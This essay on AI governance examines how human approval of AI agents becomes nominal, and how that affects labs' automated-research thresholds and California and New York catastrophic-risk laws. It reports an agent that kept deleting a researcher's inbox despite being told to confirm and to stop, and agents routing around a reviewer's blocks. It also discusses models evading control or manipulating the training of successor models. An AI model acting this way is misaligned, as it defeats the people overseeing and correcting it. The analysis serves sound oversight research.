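An organisation would also gain little from a nominal approver under this guidance. IMDA treats autonomy as one of many risk factors, alongside the agent's access to sensitive data, the scope of its actions and whether anyone can reverse them. An agent that can delete customer records can still do so when someone has to click to approve it first. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about reversibility, which depends on the action and not on who authorises it.

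IMDA advises organisations to require approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit the people who give it. It warns that very fast responses and a low override rate may be signs of rubber-stamping.

In one of its case studies, the software company Dayos scored each type of IT request by how much damage a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. It then decided what role a person would play. The agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, with no engineer involved. An engineer must approve the fix for another 30 percent, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10 percent. Dayos could not move a security change into the first group by promising that someone would approve it.

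### How approval becomes thin

An agent can formally require a person's approval while that person approves fewer and fewer of its actions individually. The simplest way this happens is through a blanket approval, which the user gives once and the software applies to later actions. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, for example, permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, but permission to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) can be permanent for that project or command.

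Approving a short command can give an agent broad permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python set-up script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, of which 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that did not tell the user enough.

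Blanket approvals are common in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 percent of active command-line users had by June 2026 written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking them first. Most of these rules were very broad. Some allowed any command, and many more allowed any Python program, which is nearly the same thing.

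A user can also turn on a setting that approves everything automatically. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Someone who keeps clicking "yes" may be tired or in a hurry, and software that offers to remember the answer can turn those approvals into a standing rule.

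Some agents ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) names the coding agent Devin as an example. A plan can give the user less detail than step-by-step requests would. For example, "remove outdated files" does not show which 600 files the agent will remove. But people seem to read plans more critically, so approving one plan may involve more judgement than approving many individual commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents and only 3 percent of its individual permission requests.

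At Level 4 the agent often has to decide which actions are important enough to ask about. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. IMDA recommends enforcing approvals through the surrounding system where possible, since an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

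Finally, another AI system can approve actions in the person's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a setting in which "Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf". A separate model checks risky actions before they run, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, describes it as "acting as a substitute for a human approver". In August 2026 Anthropic made this setting the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

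Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has a similar reviewer. It blocks about 4 percent of the actions it examines, and the agent can often find another way to continue. Users are interrupted in only about 7 percent of chats in this mode.

It's unclear which level an agent belongs to when an AI approves its actions. Feng and colleagues say an agent's user may be "human or AI", but define the user as whoever makes the initial request. An AI reviewer makes no request, so its approvals don't count as user involvement, and an agent that consults only the reviewer is close to Level 5. Suppose a company adds a coordinating agent that takes the person's request and passes the work to a second agent. The coordinator is then the second agent's user. If it also approves that agent's important actions, the second agent is at Level 4 although no human has approved anything. A rule based on these levels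 would have to specify a human approver or grade the two agents as one system.

### An agent that takes 400 actions and asks three times

Suppose an employee asks an agent to tidy a customer database and email a summary to a supplier. The agent takes 400 actions and asks for approval three times, twice before deleting records and once before sending the email. The employee therefore sees 0.75 percent of the actions beforehand.

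By default, the product requires approval before every action. Last month, the employee changed the settings to require it only for deletions and outgoing messages. On the day in question, the employee clicks "yes" on all three requests within two seconds of each appearing, without reading them.

| Basis for the classification | What it shows | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product's design | The agent asks before every action | 1 or 2 |
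| The employee's settings | The agent asks before deletions and outgoing messages | 4 |
| What happened | The employee agreed to everything unread | 5 in effect |

Each row is accurate, and a company that wanted a low level could quote the first row. Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy by its design, which rules out the third row as a formal classification. A Level 5 agent also gives the user no way to refuse, whereas this employee could have clicked "no". But they don't specify whether "design" means the product as sold or as the employee has set it up.

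Whether 0.75 percent was too little oversight depends on which three actions the employee saw. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through the company's public interface for developers appeared irreversible. At that rate, 400 actions would include about three irreversible ones. If the agent asked about those three, it asked at the right moments, and the employee is at fault for not reading the requests. If it asked about three harmless actions and sent the email without asking, even a careful approver could not have stopped it.

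The percentage also depends on what counts as an action. If 300 of the 400 only opened files, the employee saw 3 percent of the remaining 100. A person who approves few actions beforehand may still check the result. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners set limits in advance, watched the work as it happened or reviewed it afterwards, depending on the risk and how much time they had.

### What people do with approval requests

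Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission requests, up from 93 percent in an earlier Anthropic article. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so neither figure shows that users are careless.

Anthropic paid for an experiment to find out whether people notice dangerous permission requests. In it, 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks in a special environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the research firm replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The automatic reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

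The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making its automatic reviewer the default. But testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Low stakes do not easily explain that drop, which looks like fatigue. A real working day can include hundreds of requests.

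A natural remedy is to ask for approval less often. Yan tested a version of this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action separately, and another relied on an AI reviewer. The third wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule was "allow", "ask" or "never".

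The rule-writers saw about 11 requests each instead of 18, but they blocked less of the unwanted activity than either of the other groups, and 20 percentage points less than the people who approved every action. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

Fewer requests did not lead to better answers here. The groups differed in several ways, and even 18 requests a day is too few to cause much fatigue, so a larger reduction might still help programmers who face hundreds. But the result is evidence against assuming that an agent will get thoughtful answers just because it seldom asks.

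### Interrupting instead of approving

An experienced user who approves everything automatically may still be supervising, by watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic studied agent autonomy by analysing millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026 on its public developer interface and Claude Code, and used Claude to classify much of the data. The study's main figures on experience come from Claude Code.

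| | Newer users | More experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. People who approve each action have little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request. Those who let the agent run can only intervene by interrupting, and they do so nearly twice as often. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent and have not necessarily given up oversight. It argues that regulators should look at whether people can monitor and intervene effectively, and should not require approval of every action, which would "create friction without necessarily producing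 safety benefits".

This is a good argument against placing an agent in a lower tier because a human approves its actions. As with the veto on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the arrangement that counts as more autonomous may be the safer one. An expert who approves nothing but steps in when something goes wrong doesn't clearly fit any of the five levels. The agent requires no involvement, as at Level 5, but the user can stop and redirect it, as at Level 3.

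The evidence that experts supervise better is weaker. Even experienced users let about 91 percent of turns run without interruption, and most interruptions were not obviously about safety. In 32 percent of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It did not measure how much harm the interruptions prevented.

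Interrupting also requires someone to be watching. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which is easy enough to follow, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes. That is more than twice as long as the FAA's design standard recommends for pure monitoring. The person watching may also need expertise to notice a mistake. Programmers can run their software to see whether it works, but someone supervising an agent that drafts legal letters may need a lawyer's knowledge.

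The agent's own questions provide another check. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 11 percent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, and Anthropic says the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body should certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. The body could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. A developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests and, if the agent passed, issue a certificate that other developers and agents could read.

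These tests could catch an agent that fails to ask when it should, like the one that deleted the researcher's email. They would be much less likely to catch a nominal approver, because the body certifies the agent before its users have approved anything. An agent that reliably stops and displays "Allow this action?" would earn a Level 4 certificate even if everyone who later used it clicked "yes" without reading. The body could show ordinary users a set of requests with some dangerous ones slipped in, as in the experiment with the 1,053 testers. That would show whether the requests are clear enough for people to notice a problem, but not whether a particular customer's staff read them.

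A certificate covers a particular model, set of tools and operating environment. If any of these changes, the developer must apply for renewal with an updated agent and autonomy case, though the body may handle small changes quickly. Feng and colleagues' examples are a new tool that can alter a database and a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard.

They do not discuss a user who switches off approvals. The developer may never learn of the change, and the user does not hold the certificate, so has nothing to renew. A certificate based on asking before every action would be wrong from the first command in the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start without permission checks.

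The certifying body could instead grade each product by the most permissive setting it offers. This would be easy to administer, but every product that lets users turn off approvals would get the same high level, so its developer would gain nothing by choosing a careful default. It might be better to certify a locked configuration and make the employer responsible for it. An employer that unlocked the setting would have to apply for a new certificate. This wouldn't help much with individual customers, who have no administrator to lock the setting.

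Changes by the developer are simpler. When Anthropic made AI review the default, it changed who answered permission requests for many users at once. Under a certificate scheme, Anthropic would presumably have had to apply for renewal first.

### The minimum-involvement test

Feng and colleagues suggest determining an agent's level by measuring how little help it needs. They prefer this to inspecting its code, which does not show how the agent and its user interact. The evaluators choose a pass mark and first test the agent without a user. If it reaches the mark on all the main tasks, it is at Level 5. If it doesn't, they repeat the tasks with a user who gives basic help such as approvals and refusals, as at Level 4, and then with a more involved user in each later round. The agent's level is the one at which it first passes.

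The test would expose some nominal approvers. If an agent reaches the pass mark with nobody there, it is at Level 5, even if the developer has added confirmation boxes that the agent does not need. But an agent that halts until someone clicks will fail the first round and pass the second, which would put it at Level 4 even if the user approves everything without exercising any judgement. The evaluators could fix this by adding a round in which a script always answers "yes", and treating any agent that passes it as Level 5.

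The agent's level also depends on its capability, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is a separate design choice. Suppose an agent completes 70 percent of each set of tasks alone and 92 percent with approvals. It is at Level 5 if the pass mark is 65 percent and at Level 4 if the pass mark is 90 percent. If the developer installs a better model that completes 93 percent alone, the agent is at Level 5 under either mark, even though the developer has not changed when the agent asks for approval.

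A more serious problem is that the test measures task success, whereas the main reason to have an approver is to prevent harm. An agent can tidy a database perfectly and also email the customer list to a stranger. In Yan's experiment, all three groups let the agent complete most of the actions its assigned tasks required, but they differed widely in how many unwanted actions they stopped. A test based on completed tasks would have missed that difference. To detect it, the evaluators would have to include tempting but unauthorised actions in the tasks and compare how many went ahead with a real approver and with the script.

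## Remaining human work and AI companies' thresholds for automated research

A human approver can be all that keeps an AI agent below full autonomy, and human researchers can similarly keep an AI company's models below the company's own threshold for automated research. The leading companies have said they will apply stronger safeguards once their models can take over AI research. Some of their tests for this require a model to do everything that a researcher or a research team does. If people still choose the projects and sign off the results, a company can say its models have not reached that point, even if the models do nearly all the other work and research runs many times faster than before.

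### What a capability threshold triggers

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which an AI company says it will apply stronger safeguards. Companies write their own thresholds and usually decide for themselves when a model has crossed one. Most thresholds concern abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Automated AI research has its own thresholds because it could make the other dangers arrive sooner. A model that speeds up research helps produce a more capable model, which may speed up research again.

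The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines them by the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach.

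Anthropic's thresholds used to have firmer consequences. The first version of its policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not have adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The thresholds belong to the recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, so it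 had never bound itself as tightly as many readers assumed.

Crossing the threshold for automated research still has some consequences. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and an external reviewer must examine any report that covers a model above the threshold and leaves out information outsiders would need to judge the risk. Anthropic has also promised to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Other measures, such as logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for problems, are goals the company has set itself and might pursue even if no model crosses the threshold. Staying below the threshold therefore exempts Anthropic from less than it would have under the older policy.

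### Tests of full automation and tests of acceleration

Some of the companies' thresholds depend on whether AI can do all of a person's or a team's work, and others depend on how much faster research or progress becomes. The table includes Anthropic's 2025 wording for comparison.

| Policy | Full automation | Acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, March 2025 (replaced) | The work of an entry-level researcher | A dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", which combines computing power and the efficiency of methods |
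| Anthropic, July 2026 | The work of all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Twice the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, plausibly due in large part to automated research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical: a superhuman research-scientist agent | High: the equivalent of giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
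| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost | Progress substantially faster than historical rates |

All three companies use both kinds of threshold, and crossing either is enough. A remaining human task can therefore prevent a crossing only if the acceleration test also misses the model, because the company has set that threshold too high or cannot measure acceleration.

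Anthropic's threshold for full automation became much harder to cross in 2026. An entry-level researcher mostly works on problems that someone else has chosen, while a company's whole research staff also decides which problems to work on, when to abandon a project and which results to trust. A model that could do everything except choose projects might have crossed the 2025 threshold but would not cross the new one.

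On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold under the older test. It acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to set out the main risks of a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had dealt with them. The company published a report on sabotage risks anyway, so it gained little by concluding that the model was below the threshold.

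Anthropic has revised its test of acceleration twice since the rewrite. In the February version, the test was whether two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, were compressed into one. In April the company clarified that this meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. If AI normally gains a ninefold "effective scale-up" in a year, doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in the same time.

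Under the July revision, a steady overall pace does not count, even if only AI is keeping it up. Suppose progress on some index has been 10 points a year and would now slow to 5 because researchers have used up the easy improvements, but AI assistance brings it back to 10. The pace is double what it would be without AI, but the threshold is not crossed because 10 is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of a runaway process, and a steady pace is not a strong sign of one. This is reasonable, but it also means that AI could do most of the useful research at a company without meeting either of Anthropic's tests.

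OpenAI's "High" level assumes that human researchers remain and measures only how much a model helps them, so keeping people on cannot prevent a model from reaching it. The "Critical" level is easier to put off. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes the framework for not explaining how a "superhuman research-scientist" differs from models that are already superhuman at narrow tasks. A company could say that an agent is not a research scientist as long as a person gives it the research questions. The alternative test is a fivefold acceleration that lasts several months. If each model generation takes four weeks at that speed, three generations go by in about three months, before anyone can say that OpenAI has met the test.

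The phrase "any team" in Google DeepMind's wording could mean at least one team or every team. If it means every team, a single team whose work AI can't do would keep the whole company below the level. In April 2026 Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework, which adds lower "tracked" levels as an earlier warning and combines automated research and misalignment into one risk area. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the tracked levels but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

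### How fast research can run with people still in it

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original work that AI takes over, s is how many times faster AI does that share, and S is the speed-up of the whole job.

Suppose a research project would take people 100 weeks. AI takes over 95 weeks of the work and does it 100 times faster, in 0.95 weeks. People still need 5 weeks for the rest. The project now takes 5.95 weeks, which is about 17 times faster, even though people still do 5 percent of the original work.

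| Share of work automated | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the 17-fold case, people work for 5 of the 5.95 weeks, or 84 percent of the time. A visitor to the laboratory would see busy researchers who rarely wait for the AI, and would probably not guess that it had taken over most of their jobs.

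The researchers now also cause most of the delay. Making the AI instant would save less than a week, while halving the human part would save two and a half, so a company in a hurry has a strong reason to reduce the work people still do. If the 5 weeks consisted of checking results, and the checkers started approving everything in half a day, the project would take just over a week and research would run about 95 times faster. The company could still say that a person signs off on every result. Under the formula, a leftover human task hardly limits the speed-up unless someone does it properly.

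The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The tasks run in sequence. If people can do their 5 weeks while the AI does its part, the project takes 5 weeks and the speed-up is 20.
- The human part takes as long as before. If checking the AI's work adds another 5 weeks, the speed-up falls to about 9.
- The AI speeds up its whole share equally. If 20 of its 95 weeks are spent waiting for experiments on computers that run no faster, the project takes nearly 26 weeks and the speed-up is about 4.

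The last assumption is probably the weakest. Training a large model takes time no matter how quickly someone writes the code, so computing power may be a tighter limit than people.

Progress also speeds up less than research does, because each further discovery tends to take more work. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company considers a roughly fourfold gain in productivity too small to double the rate of progress. If progress rises with research speed to the power of 0.4, an invented figure that fits Anthropic's view, research that runs 4 times faster brings 1.7 times the progress, and research that runs 17 times faster brings 3.1 times. Under these assumptions, a company could go well past doubling its rate of progress while people still did 5 percent of the original work.

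METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, made the same argument, without the arithmetic, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It objected that Anthropic had treated ruling out full automation as enough to show that the risk was low. METR wrote that progress could still accelerate enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis and people only set the overall direction.

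### Evidence from task tests

The most direct way to judge whether a model can do research is to compare its results on research tasks with people's. Companies have largely run out of tasks that are hard enough. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests. *Autonomy Threat Models* reports that Mythos Preview then beat the best human performance on every automated research task in the company's set, which could no longer distinguish between strong models.

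A model that gets the maximum score on every test still does not cross a threshold of full automation, because the tests cover only part of a researcher's job. The company can always argue that the model cannot do the rest. It may well be right, but as models approach the maximum scores, its conclusion that the threshold has not been crossed depends more and more on work that nobody has tested.

Outside evaluators have the same difficulty. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success and which information to focus on.

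To assess Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest survey of public models, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

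### Asking staff whether a model could replace a colleague

Anthropic had nearly exhausted its tests, so it based its February 2026 decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so even if every employee had put the chance at 45 percent, all of them would have been recorded as answering "Unlikely".

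Five of them initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR (2026) pointed out in its original review that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had therefore counted a missing answer as a "no".

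METR had other objections to the survey. Anthropic introduced it to respondents as a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and one table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR's own experiments on programmers had also made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, largely because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research.

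These employees were also judging whether software could do jobs like their own. People who spend the day correcting an AI's mistakes know a lot about those mistakes but may overestimate how much the corrections matter, so asking them whether they are replaceable is a weak way to find out whether their role has become nominal.

### Measuring the pace of progress

A test of acceleration avoids these questions because nobody has to decide who is replaceable, but it requires measuring the pace of progress and separating AI's contribution from that of more staff and more computers.

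In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reports that the company was less confident than before that the pace had not doubled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version, which METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

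The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research from the inside. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

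The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities overall. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up.

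Even so, the two kinds of test now give different results at the same company. In September Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". METR (2026) thought the newer Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Nobody outside Anthropic has made a strong case that its models could replace its whole research staff, but there is a decent case that the company's pace of progress has doubled. If Anthropic used only the test of full automation, its research could keep accelerating for some time without coming near a threshold.

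### OpenAI's figures on unaided work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, gives some idea of how much work people still have to do. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved complex code for running models. The article also quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

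Using 46 percent as p in the formula would be a mistake, because the figure covers only tasks of one length that people had chosen to give to an agent. Somebody also has to find out which tasks succeeded. Suppose people would need three hours for each of 100 tasks, or 300 hours in total. If an agent attempts the tasks first, people spend 50 hours checking the results, at half an hour each, and 162 hours doing the 54 failed tasks themselves. The total is 212 hours, a speed-up of only 1.4 times. If they stopped checking, the work would go faster, but about half of the results would be wrong.

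The checkers are doing real work, because at this success rate a script that accepted everything would let many failures through. But the success rate doubled in seven months. If it reached 98 percent, the same half-hour check would find one failure in 50 tasks, and the checkers would be under pressure to skip it.

### Whether the evaluations remove the people

The companies' best defence is that their thresholds depend on what models can do, not on staffing. Anthropic's test is whether its models "would be able to" substitute for its researchers. If they could, they cross the threshold even if Anthropic keeps every researcher. Under this wording, unlike with a nominal driver who can keep a car at Level 2, keeping a nominal researcher does not keep a model below the threshold.

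The work left to humans can also be a real bottleneck. An agent that chooses projects 100 times faster than a person achieves little if it chooses the wrong ones, and METR saw Mythos 5 struggle with roughly this kind of choice. Experts disagree about how long such limits will last. Some observers expect fully automated research and a rapid acceleration, while others see AI as an ordinary extension of existing research software, according to *When AI Builds AI*, which came from a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

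People may also be valuable as a check. Anthropic's policy warns that a model in heavy use inside an AI company could manipulate how its successors are trained. A researcher who spends a week examining results before the next training run slows the work down, but may also notice something wrong. This is a good reason to keep researchers, but it doesn't show whether a model could do the research without them. A company that keeps people only for safety may already have crossed a threshold based on what its models can do.

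The defence would be more convincing if companies tested their models without human help. Most of their evaluations leave the disputed steps to people. In METR's software tests and OpenAI's count of completed tasks, someone had picked the problem before the agent started. High scores on such tasks don't show whether a model could run a research programme, because nobody asked it to choose a problem. One of METR's tests for Mythos 5.1, called Sunlight, comes closer to testing this because the agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report.

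A company could also run the same model on two research programmes for six weeks. In one, experienced researchers choose the projects and decide which results to trust. In the other, a script accepts the model's first choice of project and approves every result. If the first programme produces much more knowledge, or avoids serious mistakes that the second makes, the researchers are making a real contribution. If the two do equally well, the company should stop citing the researchers' role as evidence that the model has not crossed the threshold. OpenAI's median researcher uses about $2,400 of AI a day, or $72,000 over 30 working days. The computers for the experiments would cost far more, and one pair of programmes would prove little without repeats. The test would therefore be expensive, but it would cost little compared with what these companies spend on research.

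Evaluating a model is AI research, since it involves designing tests, running them and interpreting the results. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates that AI systems might come to do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments, and it calls for very high standards of evidence in case they manipulate that work. The chief executive and another senior officer make the final decision on each Risk Report. If AI did everything up to that decision and the two officers merely signed, the report could truthfully list their signatures among the tasks that AI had not taken over.

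## Laws that apply only when human oversight is missing

AI companies write their own capability thresholds, but California law defines catastrophic risk, and New York's matching law takes effect on 1 January 2027. One part of that definition applies to a model's actions only if no human was meaningfully overseeing them. US weapons policy similarly distinguishes weapons whose targets a person selects from weapons that select their own.

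### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes frontier models as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the things in the table.

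| What the model does | Does human oversight matter? | If a person approves every step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | No | Still counts |
| Carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | Yes | May not count |
| Evades the control of its developer or user | No | Still counts |

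The middle row counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so it is the only route a nominal human can close. The last row arguably still applies if an agent disguises a harmful command as a routine request and the approver clicks "yes", because the agent has evaded its user's control. An agent that asks openly has not evaded control, even if the approver clicks "yes" without reading the request.

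Under the wording "no ... oversight, intervention, or supervision", conduct meets the definition only if all three are missing. Summaries tend to lose this. The law firm Goodwin (2025) shortens the phrase to "meaningful human oversight", while the Future of Privacy Forum refers to intervention. Someone who watches an agent all day and never steps in has supplied oversight but no intervention, and under the statute's wording that could be enough to take the conduct out of the definition. "Meaningful" presumably applies to all three nouns, since "human" plainly does, and otherwise a single trivial intervention would be enough.

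### What the definition controls

Having a nominal human overseer does not exempt a company from SB 53, because coverage depends on computing power and, for the heavier duties, on annual revenue above $500 million. The law's definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers the company has to write about, assess and report.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. According to Brookings, the developer must review the framework every year and must publish a transparency report, including the results of its risk assessments, before it releases or modifies a frontier model. The bill's digest, on CalMatters, adds that the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. If a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, the developer must report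 the incident, generally within 15 days.

Suppose a developer runs agents on its own servers, and an employee approves 500 of their requests a day, which leaves less than a minute for each. The developer considers whether an agent could attack another firm's systems and do more than $1 billion in damage. If the employee's approval counts as meaningful oversight, the developer could argue that such an attack isn't a catastrophic risk and leave it out of the summary. The developer makes that judgement itself, and the state would have little reason to suspect an omission.

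A good answer to this argument is that the law covers foreseeable risks, and it is foreseeable that a person who approves 500 requests a day will stop reading them. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous permission requests makes this hard for a developer to deny. On this reasoning, the company would have to assess what its agents might do while the employee isn't paying attention, even if the employee is careful today. However, SB 53 does not say this explicitly, and it does not define "meaningful", a word that data protection regulators have had to explain at some length.

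### New York's matching law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendments replaced the original definition of serious harm with California's "catastrophic risk", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York and California laws now share this definition and require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

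New York therefore has the same gap. The state might be able to fill it more easily, because the Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office could perhaps specify what meaningful oversight requires, if its power extends that far.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

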